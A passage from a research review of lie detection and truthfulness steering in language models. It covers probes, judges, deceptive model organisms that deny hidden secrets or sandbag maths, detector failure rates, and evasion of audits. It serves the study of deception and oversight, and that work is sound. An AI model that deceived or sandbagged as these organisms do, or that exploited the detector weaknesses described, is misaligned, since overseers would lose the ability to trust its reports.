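The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using that dataset's own labels. Even if all the probes were equally good, the highest of many noisy scores would be above average. Natarajan and colleagues also chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, where it ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. The differences between probes are therefore partly real. On newly generated examples of each type of deception, the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the three best probes for only 8. Knowing the type of lie in advance helps, but less reliably than one would expect from the gain of 0.108.

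In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and it truthfully admits that Boeing knew about a software problem. The general probe flags this answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies does not. The researchers suggest that the general probe classifies honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The failures on the format test fit this explanation.

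### Limiting a probe to directions that transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) keep the original training data but restrict which parts of the activations the probe can use. They trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on other kinds of deception. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on a dataset about concealing insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

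They then used labelled examples from the new dataset to search the first 100 principal components of the training activations for a small set that transferred well. The probe still learned its weights from role-play alone. With 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset, it performed almost as well as a probe trained on the new data. The components that the ordinary probe relied on most were generally not the ones that transferred.

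Someone monitoring for a new kind of lie would not have those labels, so Yoo and Skapars looked for a way to choose components without them. They gave a language model the training examples at the two extremes of each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. Probes restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. The best components found with labels scored 0.929 and 0.832, so the language model's choices closed this much of the gap:

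insider trading: (0.881 − 0.706)/(0.929 − 0.706) = 78%

sandbagging: (0.662 − 0.606)/(0.832 − 0.606) = 25%

These results come from one model and one training dataset. They show that role-play data can contain a more general signal than the one an ordinary probe learns from it, but the method for finding that signal without labels did poorly on sandbagging.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) found a persona direction without using labelled lies. They asked models to answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, then took the difference between the two groups' means. This direction transferred to several datasets of deception. Probes restricted to the three main components of variation among the characters transferred better than ordinary probes on most pairs of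 datasets, though they sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The two models tested had only 3 and 8 billion parameters.

### When a lie and an honest denial are the same sentence

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, built persona directions for four larger models. They added ten roles, including four characters who know an answer and claim not to. They tested the directions on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies that the same four models had written. The table compares the average AUROC when training and test datasets differ:

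| Model | Probe trained on one dataset | Persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.732 | 0.916 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.716 | 0.810 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.746 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.559 | 0.453 |

Qwen had stayed fully in character in only 28% of its answers. A new prompt raised this to 69%, but the AUROC rose only to 0.469, so breaking character was not the main problem.

The advantage over ordinary probes may also come mostly from more varied training data. On Llama, a probe trained on several datasets together scored 0.915, compared with 0.917 for the persona direction, once the researchers left out one unusual dataset.

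In that dataset, the model sometimes lies by denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. Other denials are honest. Llama gave the exact reply "I do not know the answer." 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly, so nobody can tell from the reply alone whether it is a lie.

A high score on the whole dataset says little about whether a detector can do so. Consider a rule that flags every denial without looking at the activations. It flags 125 of Llama's 139 lies but only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies, because most honest replies say that the model knows the answer. For a detector with only two possible scores,

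AUROC = (1 + share of lies flagged − share of honest replies flagged)/2

which here is (1 + 0.899 − 0.068)/2 = 0.916. The persona direction scored 0.912, no better than this rule. A direction built only from the ten new roles flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and almost none of the honest claims to know. It was responding to the words of a denial.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a second direction based on what the model knows. They used 60 questions that the model could answer with certainty and 60 about private, unrecorded details that nobody could know. Invented examples of the two kinds are "What is the capital of France?" and "How many coins were in a certain shopkeeper's pocket last Tuesday?" After every question, they inserted the same denial as the model's reply, in two wordings. The knowledge direction is the difference of means between replies to the known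 questions and replies to the unknowable ones.

The denial is worded the same in both cases, so its wording can't contribute to this difference. It is false when the model knows the answer and true when the answer is unknowable.

The researchers compared this direction with 1,000 random ones, because beating 0.5 is not enough. Lies and honest denials answer different questions, so their activations may differ in topic as well as in what the model knows, and even a random direction can pick up part of such a difference. In Llama, the middle 95% of random directions reached an AUROC of 0.733. A direction has to exceed that limit before its score is evidence of anything specific. The next table covers only replies with the same wording, or the same opening sentence in Gemma's case:

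| Model | Lies / honest | Instruction-pair probe | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78 / 112 | 0.779 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 494 / 729 | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 435 / 128 | 0.543 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 34 / 85 | 0.481 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction scores clearly above the random limit in Llama and Mistral and narrowly above it in Qwen. It does not beat the limit in Gemma, but with only 34 lies that result is inconclusive. In Llama, the knowledge direction also scores higher than the instruction-pair probe, but the difference is within the margin of error. The persona direction scores below the limit or close to it in every model, although Mahadik and Skapars' original version scored 0.784 in Mistral.

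Even the successes don't prove that the direction tracks what the model knows. A question that nobody can answer differs from an answerable question whose answer this model doesn't know, and the training questions used the benchmark's template. Removing the template barely changed the scores on identical replies in Llama and Mistral, but it greatly weakened transfer to other lies in Mistral. The direction also ranked Gemma's instructed lies backwards, with an AUROC of 0.277. On models trained to hide a fact, it narrowly succeeded in Llama and failed in Mistral.

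Detectors that ranked lies above honest answers fairly well still missed most lies when limited to a 1% false positive rate. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, the best of six detectors caught 47% of the lies in Llama, 43% in Gemma, 23% in Mistral and 3% in Qwen. Zhang and colleagues' probe for false reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false positives on 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% when it allowed 2%.

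### Fine-tuning a whole model as the detector

The failures might be due to the simplicity of linear probes or to training on text the model did not write. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) addressed both possibilities in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by fine-tuning detectors on text that models wrote. They collected lies that models told in 12 settings, including ones with pressure from an employer, user opinions, and threats that discouraged good performance. They identified lies by comparing answers given with and without pressure, much as the MASK benchmark does. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases and changed about a quarter of the labels.

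Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a conversation contained a lie, using about 5,000 examples covering half of the lie types. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help. Whether a detector transferred depended on how similar the lies were on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that pretended to be bad at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

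Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **The model may not know why it gave its answer.** In one setting, a star marks the correct option in earlier examples. The model then picks a wrong option that has a star and justifies it without mentioning the star. If the part of the process that writes the explanation has no access to the effect of the star, the model is making up a plausible reason and not hiding the real one.
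- **Some labelled lies may be reflexes.** A model that is unsure of its answer may agree with the user because of how the question is framed, with no plan to mislead. A detector trained on such cases learns to spot agreement.
- **The context may change what the model believes.** A model playing a company spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in that role. If so, a contradiction with its neutral answer is not a lie, and the detector learns to spot the change of role.

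The first explanation concerns lies the model cannot recognise, while the other two imply that some of the labels are wrong. If those two are right, poor transfer partly reflects a training set that groups different behaviours under one label. None of the three has been tested directly. Models detected lies better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves, which fits the first explanation, but they may also have avoided admitting a lie to stay in character.

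Larger models did well without fine-tuning. Qwen3-235B detected its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. Many of these lies therefore left enough evidence in the conversation for a capable reader to detect them, whereas an ambiguous "I do not know" is not enough evidence on its own.

### Larger and more varied training data

*Telling FIBS* provides the strongest evidence that probes can generalise further. Its training set has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and most labels depend only on whether the model contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. In about three quarters of the examples, the model gives an answer and then replies to a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, and the reverse holds for "No". To detect the lie, a probe therefore has to use information about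 the earlier answer as well as the reply.

The most complex of these probes is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. In one test, two models with different hidden goals both denied having a particular goal. Only one of them had it, so its denial was a lie and the other model's was honest. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate. The transcripts have the same structure, which removes the differences between questions that complicate the test by Al Zami and colleagues. But the activations come from two different models, so the probe might benefit from differences between them that are unrelated to lying.

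It is hard to say why this approach succeeded where fine-tuned detectors failed, because the two differed in several ways. The training set was much larger, the estimated share of wrong labels was under 1%, and the probe used activations instead of the model's answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied some of these factors separately, using lies from four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. For lie types that were in the training data, access to a single layer of activations gave most of the benefit. For new types, using more layers did not always help, but larger probes continued to do better.

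## Detecting lies that training has instilled

Most of the lies in these experiments came from instructions or pressure in the prompt. A developer may worry more about a model that learned a hidden goal during training and lies to protect it, with nothing in the prompt to explain the lie. Researchers lack good examples of such models, so they test detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to deceive. But training a model to say something false does not guarantee that it lies.

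### Lies, false beliefs and reflexes

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to say the sky is green. The model may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may have come to believe the sky is green, in which case it is sincere but wrong. Or it may have learned to answer "green" whenever someone asks about the sky, without representing the answer as false. Hopkins and colleagues compare a model with this kind of reflex to a stick insect, which misleads observers without planning to.

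The output is the same in all three cases, but a perfect lie detector would flag only the model that still believes the sky is blue. This makes results on model organisms hard to interpret. If a detector flags nothing, it may have missed a lie, or there may have been no lie. If it flags the model, it may be responding to some other effect of the fine-tuning.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. For three families, the creators had checked only that the model showed the intended behaviour. One of these is a set of models that underperform on tests, and its creators wrote that the models probably don't think of themselves as underperforming. Another family gives hints about a secret word that never appears in the training data, but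 a model might learn to give suitable hints without representing the word. The best evidence was for Gender Secret, a family that assumes the user's gender and denies knowing it. Its creators had tested it on requests where gender matters but nobody mentions it.

Many organisms are also built from Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Without any special training, it falsely answered "yes" to 4 of 22 questions about its goals and training, including whether it had a hidden objective. Cooney and colleagues then asked it 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours that it did not have. For each behaviour, it claimed to have it in 7 or 8 of the 40 answers, while two newer Qwen models did so in at most one. An organism built from Llama 3.3 70B may therefore deny its hidden behaviour by mistake.

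Labels can be wrong for prompted lies too. In one part of Liars' Bench, a model counts as lying if it gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it answers correctly in harmless contexts. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the official answers, it disagreed with 34% of them in the examples labelled as lies and 13% in those labelled honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, but a spot check by hand suggested that many of the official answers were wrong.

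### Thirteen models that reason about a secret

Cooney and colleagues built their own organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained each model to show one of seven behaviours:

| Organism | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| Gender Secret, female | Assumes the user is a woman |
| Gender Secret, male | Assumes the user is a man |
| Maths Sandbagger | Makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, but not in other languages |
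| Animal Welfare | Dodges requests that could increase animal suffering, such as one for a foie gras recipe |
| Contextual Optimism | Gives uncritical praise to users who seem to be researchers at Anthropic |
| Hallucinates Citations | Invents sources when answering questions about AI safety |
| Self Promotion | Subtly presents itself as better than rival models |

Two base models and seven behaviours would give 14 organisms, but one did not lie consistently enough to use.

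To make an organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to think openly about it in its reasoning but deny it in its answer. The base model responded to about 2,000 synthetic questions, along with ordinary trivia, under this prompt. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the transcripts for consistency. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the edited transcripts, so that it would behave as though the prompt were still there.

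They asked each organism direct questions about its secret and control questions that it should answer honestly. For example, they asked the Gender Secret models about the user's gender, which the models would falsely deny knowing, and about the user's age or hair colour, which the models could honestly deny knowing. A detector that merely flags denials would therefore do badly.

Cooney and colleagues checked what the models believed mainly by reading their written reasoning. In one transcript, a user asks whether the model thinks the user is male or female. The model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But they had trained the models on reasoning of this kind, so a model could write "I know the user is female"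 out of habit, without believing it.

To test this, they used tasks unlike those in the training data, where the belief would affect the response without anyone asking about it. One task was to translate into French a passage that begins "Yesterday I went to the bakery on the corner". The speaker's gender changes the spelling of some French words, so a woman would write "je suis allée" and "contente" where a man would write "je suis allé" and "content". The female Gender Secret model used the feminine forms.

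On tasks of this kind, the organisms' assumptions about gender matched their training in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. One earlier organism, trained to assume that users are female, assumed they were male 23% of the time. On 94% of new maths questions, some of them disguised as word puzzles, the Maths Sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming. A score of 100% isn't necessary, because a model can often give an acceptable answer without using the belief.

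These results make a narrow reflex unlikely for the gender and maths organisms. For the other four behaviours, the evidence of belief comes mainly from the reasoning. A model that chooses a feminine word ending may still not represent its later denial as false, so the gender organisms need both checks.

### Four ways to detect the lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. One, a GPT-5.5 Pro judge, read the conversation and the model's reasoning but not the system prompt. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a detection. Another, the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, uses the model's activations over the answer but not the reasoning.

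Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe reads a model's activation at its answer to a follow-up question. To train the probe, they prompted models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then keep up the lie. Each model said which country a city was in, then answered "Did you lie in the last message?" with yes or no. A model following these prompts answers "no" both when it is honest and when it keeps up a lie, so a "no" alone doesn't determine the label, as with the follow-up questions in *Telling FIBS*. Asking instead whether the answer was honest or truthful lowered median balanced accuracy on prompted lies only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.79.

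The last detector uses 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. For each question, it records the difference between the model's log probabilities of "yes" and "no", and a logistic regression classifies the 50 differences. The detector needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations.

The researchers trained the last three detectors separately for each model, including each organism, using lies told under instruction. If a detector fails on an organism, the reason therefore cannot simply be that fine-tuning rotated a direction found in the base model. They set each threshold to flag 1% of the model's replies to ordinary instructions.

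### Prompted lies in 31 models

Most earlier evidence came from models no more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, and discouraging results from Anthropic on Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the possibility that detection gets harder as models improve. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters on trivia questions, using 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain its lie if challenged.

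All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability. This trend is encouraging but has exceptions. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, which had the highest capability score, and 0.93 on the lower-ranked Qwen 3.5 27B.

Part of the trend in the judge's scores probably reflects whether the model writes out reasoning that the judge can read. The judge scored only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 on Gemma 3 27B, which do not normally reason before they answer, but 0.85 on the much smaller Qwen3 4B, which can. Some of the prompts involve role-play, which might change what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues therefore recommend using these data mainly to compare detectors.

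### Trained lies

The results were much worse on the organisms. This table gives the median scores on prompted lies and on trained ones:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

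The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies in the two base models.

Judging by AUROC, the instruction-pair probe separated trained lies from honest answers as well as the Did-You-Lie probe did, but its threshold was in the wrong place. If the scores of lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. But finding that threshold would require labelled examples of trained lies, which someone auditing a new model would not have.

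The judge's score is hard to compare with the others because the judge reads the model's reasoning, and the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. This excluded cases where the model kept its secret out of its reasoning too, which are the lies the judge would be most likely to miss. The Did-You-Lie probe may share some of this advantage, because a reasoning model can think about the follow-up question before it answers yes or no, and the activation at the answer can reflect that reasoning.

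To show that a model organism is lying, researchers must first detect its real belief, so they can only test lie detectors on lies they can already detect by some method.

To test whether training had caused the drops, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Gender Secret system prompts to a Qwen 3.5 27B that had not been fine-tuned. This model told the same lies as the organisms.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy when prompted to keep the gender secret |
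|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.50 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.51 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.85 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated-questions method failed even on prompted lies, without fine-tuning, so the kind of lie is enough to explain their poor results. Both were trained on false statements about facts and did not transfer to false denials about the user. The Did-You-Lie probe worked on the prompted lies, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its drop in performance.

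The Did-You-Lie probe may still have failed because fine-tuning made real lies harder to detect, or because it turned some of the lies into reflexes that a lie detector should not flag. It could have failed on the maths and citation organisms for different reasons. The control is also limited to one kind of secret in one base model.

As another control, Al Zami and colleagues ran the original model on the organism's transcripts. The original model never learned the secret, so a detector that separates lies from honest answers using that model's activations is responding to the text. For an older Gender Secret organism built on Llama 3.3 70B, their knowledge direction had an AUROC of 0.861 in the organism and 0.629 in the original model. Some of the signal therefore came from the fine-tuned model's own state, although random directions in the organism reached 0.824.

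### How a threshold can mislead

A probe that scores every token needs a rule for turning those scores into a decision about the whole reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described averaging the scores over each reply, so the threshold should be a value that only 1% of the averages for honest replies exceed. When Cooney and colleagues replicated the probe, they found that the released code instead pooled the token scores from all the replies and set the threshold at a value that 1% of those scores exceeded.

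This can go wrong. Suppose 98 of 100 honest replies have 200 tokens each, and none of those tokens scores above 1. The other two replies have 5 tokens each. Every token scores 3 in one of them and 4 in the other. These short replies contribute only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, far less than 1%, so the pooled threshold is at most 1. It flags both short replies, which makes the false positive rate at least 2%. The correct threshold is between 3 and 4. The pooled threshold would catch a lie with an average score of 2, but the correct one would miss it.

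Correcting the threshold reduced the share of lies that the same probe caught on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2%. This is a reason to be cautious about their published detection rates of 95% to 99%.

Suppose a company uses the corrected probe to check 100,000 responses, of which 1,000 are lies:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 732 | 268 |
| Honest responses | 990 | 98,010 |

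Of the 1,722 flagged responses, 732 are lies, so about 43% of the flags are correct. If the detection rate were 96%, with the same false positive rate, 49% would be correct. Correcting the detection rate has a much larger effect on the number of missed lies, which rises from 40 to 268.

Even 43% may be too high, because the false positive rate may be higher on the company's responses than on the text used to set the threshold. If the rate were 5%, there would be 4,950 false alarms and only 13% of the flags would be right. A threshold can also be too strict for the new data. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe whose AUROC on false denials of hazardous knowledge was 0.936, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies, it detected none of the 139 lies.

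### A competition between detectors

Nineteen teams submitted lie detectors to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a competition held in July. The tested models had 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some were prompted to lie, and others were fine-tuned to lie. Nine independent groups prepared the datasets, and the organisers ranked detectors by their average AUROC on data the teams had not seen.

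EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, published results on the two validation sets. These are averages over three model families:

| Detector | AUROC, easier set | AUROC, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Basic judge, reading only the text | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI's text-only method | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI's method with access to internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

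EleutherAI's text-only method used a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims and decided whether the reply was deceptive. The researchers asked for this decision twice, with the options in opposite orders, to cancel any preference for the option listed first or second.

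Access to the suspect model's internals added only a little. The main addition was to show the suspect its own conversation as if it were someone else's and measure how much more likely it was to answer "no" than "yes" when asked whether the reply was accurate and honest. EleutherAI used a probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no claims to check.

The judge did so well partly because many of the lies contradicted facts it had learned. EleutherAI tested how much such knowledge could help, using 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. Every question had the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," which was a lie for the first set and honest for the second. Three judges separated the lies from the honest denials with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether the small judge could answer the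 question itself predicted lies better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from similar text, so they can often answer the same questions.

This shortcut doesn't help with secrets the judge can't know. In the same experiments, judges did no better than chance on denials about the suspect model itself, the kind of lie Cooney and colleagues' organisms tell. Good results on factual lies therefore don't show that a text-only judge would detect a hidden goal.

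Probes did better in the final test than expected from the validation scores. Al Zami and colleagues ran an instruction-pair probe on eight of the ten final datasets. Its average AUROC of 0.784 would have placed it fifth among 30 entries, and the top entry averaged 0.868. The winning method among those with access to internals was to have the suspect model judge its own transcript.

But a probe that does well on average can still rank lies as less deceptive than honest answers on some datasets. EleutherAI tested five fixed probes on a wide range of deception datasets, and each did this on at least one.

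### Evidence for an audit and proof of belief

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can help auditors find problems when they combine it with other tools. A detector could do this even if it detected general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of escaping human control". A safety argument could rest on such a claim even if the model were trying to deceive its developers.

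A simple calculation shows why the strong hope is harder to meet. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the model denies it. Their detector catches 31% of such lies and flags 1% of honest denials, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If it flags the denial, the chance that the model has the goal rises to

(0.1 × 0.31)/(0.1 × 0.31 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 78%

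If it doesn't, the chance falls only to

(0.1 × 0.69)/(0.1 × 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 7%

A flag from this detector would justify an investigation, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence that the model is safe. Asking the question in many ways might not help much, because a detector that misses a lie under one phrasing may also miss it under the others.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors know the detection rate for the model they are testing. They would have to estimate it from model organisms, and a real hidden goal might arise differently from one copied from a system prompt. A capable model might also recognise the test and make its lies easy to detect there while lying more subtly elsewhere.

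Cooney and colleagues also did not train their model organisms to evade the detectors. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained to evade a method for reading hidden knowledge and succeeded. That paper recommends using the method alongside other checks in an audit.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach and that the weak hope is still plausible. Their results support this, though better detectors may come closer to the strong hope. The researchers suggest training on many kinds of organism and using more than one layer, an approach that already worked well on denials of hidden goals in *Telling FIBS*. But training can give a model a harmful tendency that it cannot report. Even an excellent lie detector would miss this tendency, because the model's denial would be an honest mistake. Auditors would have to find it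 by studying the model's behavior.

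## Steering a model toward true or honest answers

A lie detector can flag a false answer, but it can't supply a true one. Steering tries to get a better answer from the same model by changing its activations while it writes. Most steering methods follow five steps:

1. Collect contrast pairs, such as a true and a false answer to the same question.
2. Compute a direction from their activations, usually the difference of means.
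3. Choose the layers or attention heads to change.
4. Choose the strength of the push.
5. Test the steered model on both the target behaviour and unrelated tasks.

Researchers usually choose the settings for steps 3 and 4 by trying many of them, so the final test needs questions that weren't used to make that choice. Strong steering can also make a model's answers vague or incoherent, and some measures of truthfulness give vague answers higher scores.

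### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

Most of the evidence on truthful steering comes from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest GPT-3 model's answer was seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on that model and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them.

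An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always said "No comment" would be 100% truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. The best GPT-3 setup was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same measures.

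Later papers often multiply the two scores together. A model that is 90% truthful and 40% informative gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, while one that scores 70% on both gets 49% and ranks higher, even though it makes more false statements.

The product of the truthful and informative rates can differ from the share of answers that are both. Suppose two models each give 100 answers, and all the uninformative ones are evasions, which count as truthful. The first model gives 60 evasions and 10 false answers, so it is 90% truthful and 40% informative. The product is 36%, but only 30% of its answers are both. The second gives 30 evasions and 30 false answers, so it is 70% truthful and 70% informative. The product is 49%, but only 40% of its answers are both. Papers differ in which of these scores they report and in their prompts and judges, so scores are comparable only within a paper.

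TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version. In its MC1 form, the model gets a question right if it assigns the one true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones.

### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues steered individual attention heads. Each head produces a short vector z, and a matrix Q converts z into an addition to the residual stream. Their method, inference-time intervention (ITI), works as follows:

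1. Join each TruthfulQA question to its true and false reference answers, which gives 5,918 question-answer pairs, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a separate logistic regression probe on each head.
3. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes. In LLaMA-7B the best probe was 83.3% accurate, while many were near chance.
4. For each chosen head, find the direction θ from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones, scaled to length 1. Also measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
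5. Shift the output of each chosen head at every token the model generates.

The shift is

z' = z + ασθ

and the attention block's update to the residual stream becomes

h_mid = h + Σ Q(z + ασθ)

where the sum runs over the heads in the layer, and θ is zero for heads that the researchers did not choose. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and α = 15. If σ is 0.2 for some head, the push has length 15 × 0.2 = 3. Fifteen standard deviations is a very large push for one head, but most heads receive none. Because the added term never changes, a developer can also store it permanently in the layer's bias, so that steering costs nothing extra at run time.

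Both the direction and the choice of heads mattered. With the strength tuned separately for each direction, LLaMA-7B's combined score rose from 30.5% to 42.3% with the difference-of-means direction, but to 34.8% with the probe's own direction and 31.2% with a random one. Steering every head instead of a selected group raised it to 35.4%.

In its best-known results, ITI raised the scores of two models fine-tuned from LLaMA, Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%. These were large gains in 2023, but prompting was already competitive. When each method could use 5% of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 43.5% with ITI, 49.5% with example answers in its prompt and 51.4% with both.

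Steering also had drawbacks. Vicuna's truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but judging by the combined scores, its informativeness fell from about 93% to 84%. Its prediction loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.63 to 3.36. As Li and colleagues increased the steering strength α in LLaMA-7B, the combined score rose and then fell, and the model answered "I have no comment" more often.

Li and colleagues then applied the TruthfulQA directions, unchanged, to three other sets of questions. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points on real Google queries, 1.5 on trivia and about 4.5 on the MMLU exam questions. On TruthfulQA itself it rose by only 3.1 points, from 25.7% to 28.8%, so the directions seem to transfer reasonably well. The much larger gains on written answers may be specific to that format.

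### Steering the residual stream

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied a similar idea to the residual stream, with no search for individual heads. Each contrast pair in their method, CAA, is a multiple-choice question followed by one of two answer letters. For a hallucination vector, one letter selects an invented answer and the other a factual one. The vector is the average difference between the activations at the two letters:

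v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, target letter) − h(question, opposite letter)]

The activations at "A" and "B" also differ because the letters differ. If "A" is the target in half of the pairs, this difference cancels in the average.

To choose a layer, the researchers steered at each one with multipliers of 1 and −1 and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 worked best in the 7-billion-parameter model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They limited the range of multipliers because larger ones made the written answers worse.

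In the 13B model, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the invented answer from 0.54 to 0.42. A system prompt against hallucination lowered it to 0.47, and using both gave 0.42, the same as steering alone. Steering also carried over to written answers better than fine-tuning did. In the 7B model, GPT-4's rating of hallucination in the written answers fell from 3.28 to 2.60 with steering, but rose to 3.96 after fine-tuning on the factual multiple-choice answers.

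In experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the model's average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.57 on MMLU questions reduced to two options. Guessing gives 0.50, so the model lost almost half of its margin over guessing. Their conclusion that steering did not significantly affect general ability is therefore too generous for this vector.

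*Representation Engineering* (2023) describes how to build steering vectors from contrasting instructions. The model processes the same text once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to be dishonest. Principal component analysis finds the main direction of variation among the resulting differences in activations, and this direction serves as a fixed steering vector. The paper also describes two stronger alternatives. The first, called a contrast vector, is the difference in activations between the two instructions, recomputed for each new input, which takes more than three times as much computation. The second trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to reproduce the contrast vector's effect without the extra runs.

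The paper reports these MC1 accuracies on TruthfulQA, with vectors built from unrelated instruction data:

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Fixed vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Contrast vector for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained adapter | 42.3% | 47.5% |

The fixed steering vector helped much less than the one computed for each input, which suggests that the best vector depends on the input.

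### Adapting the push to the input

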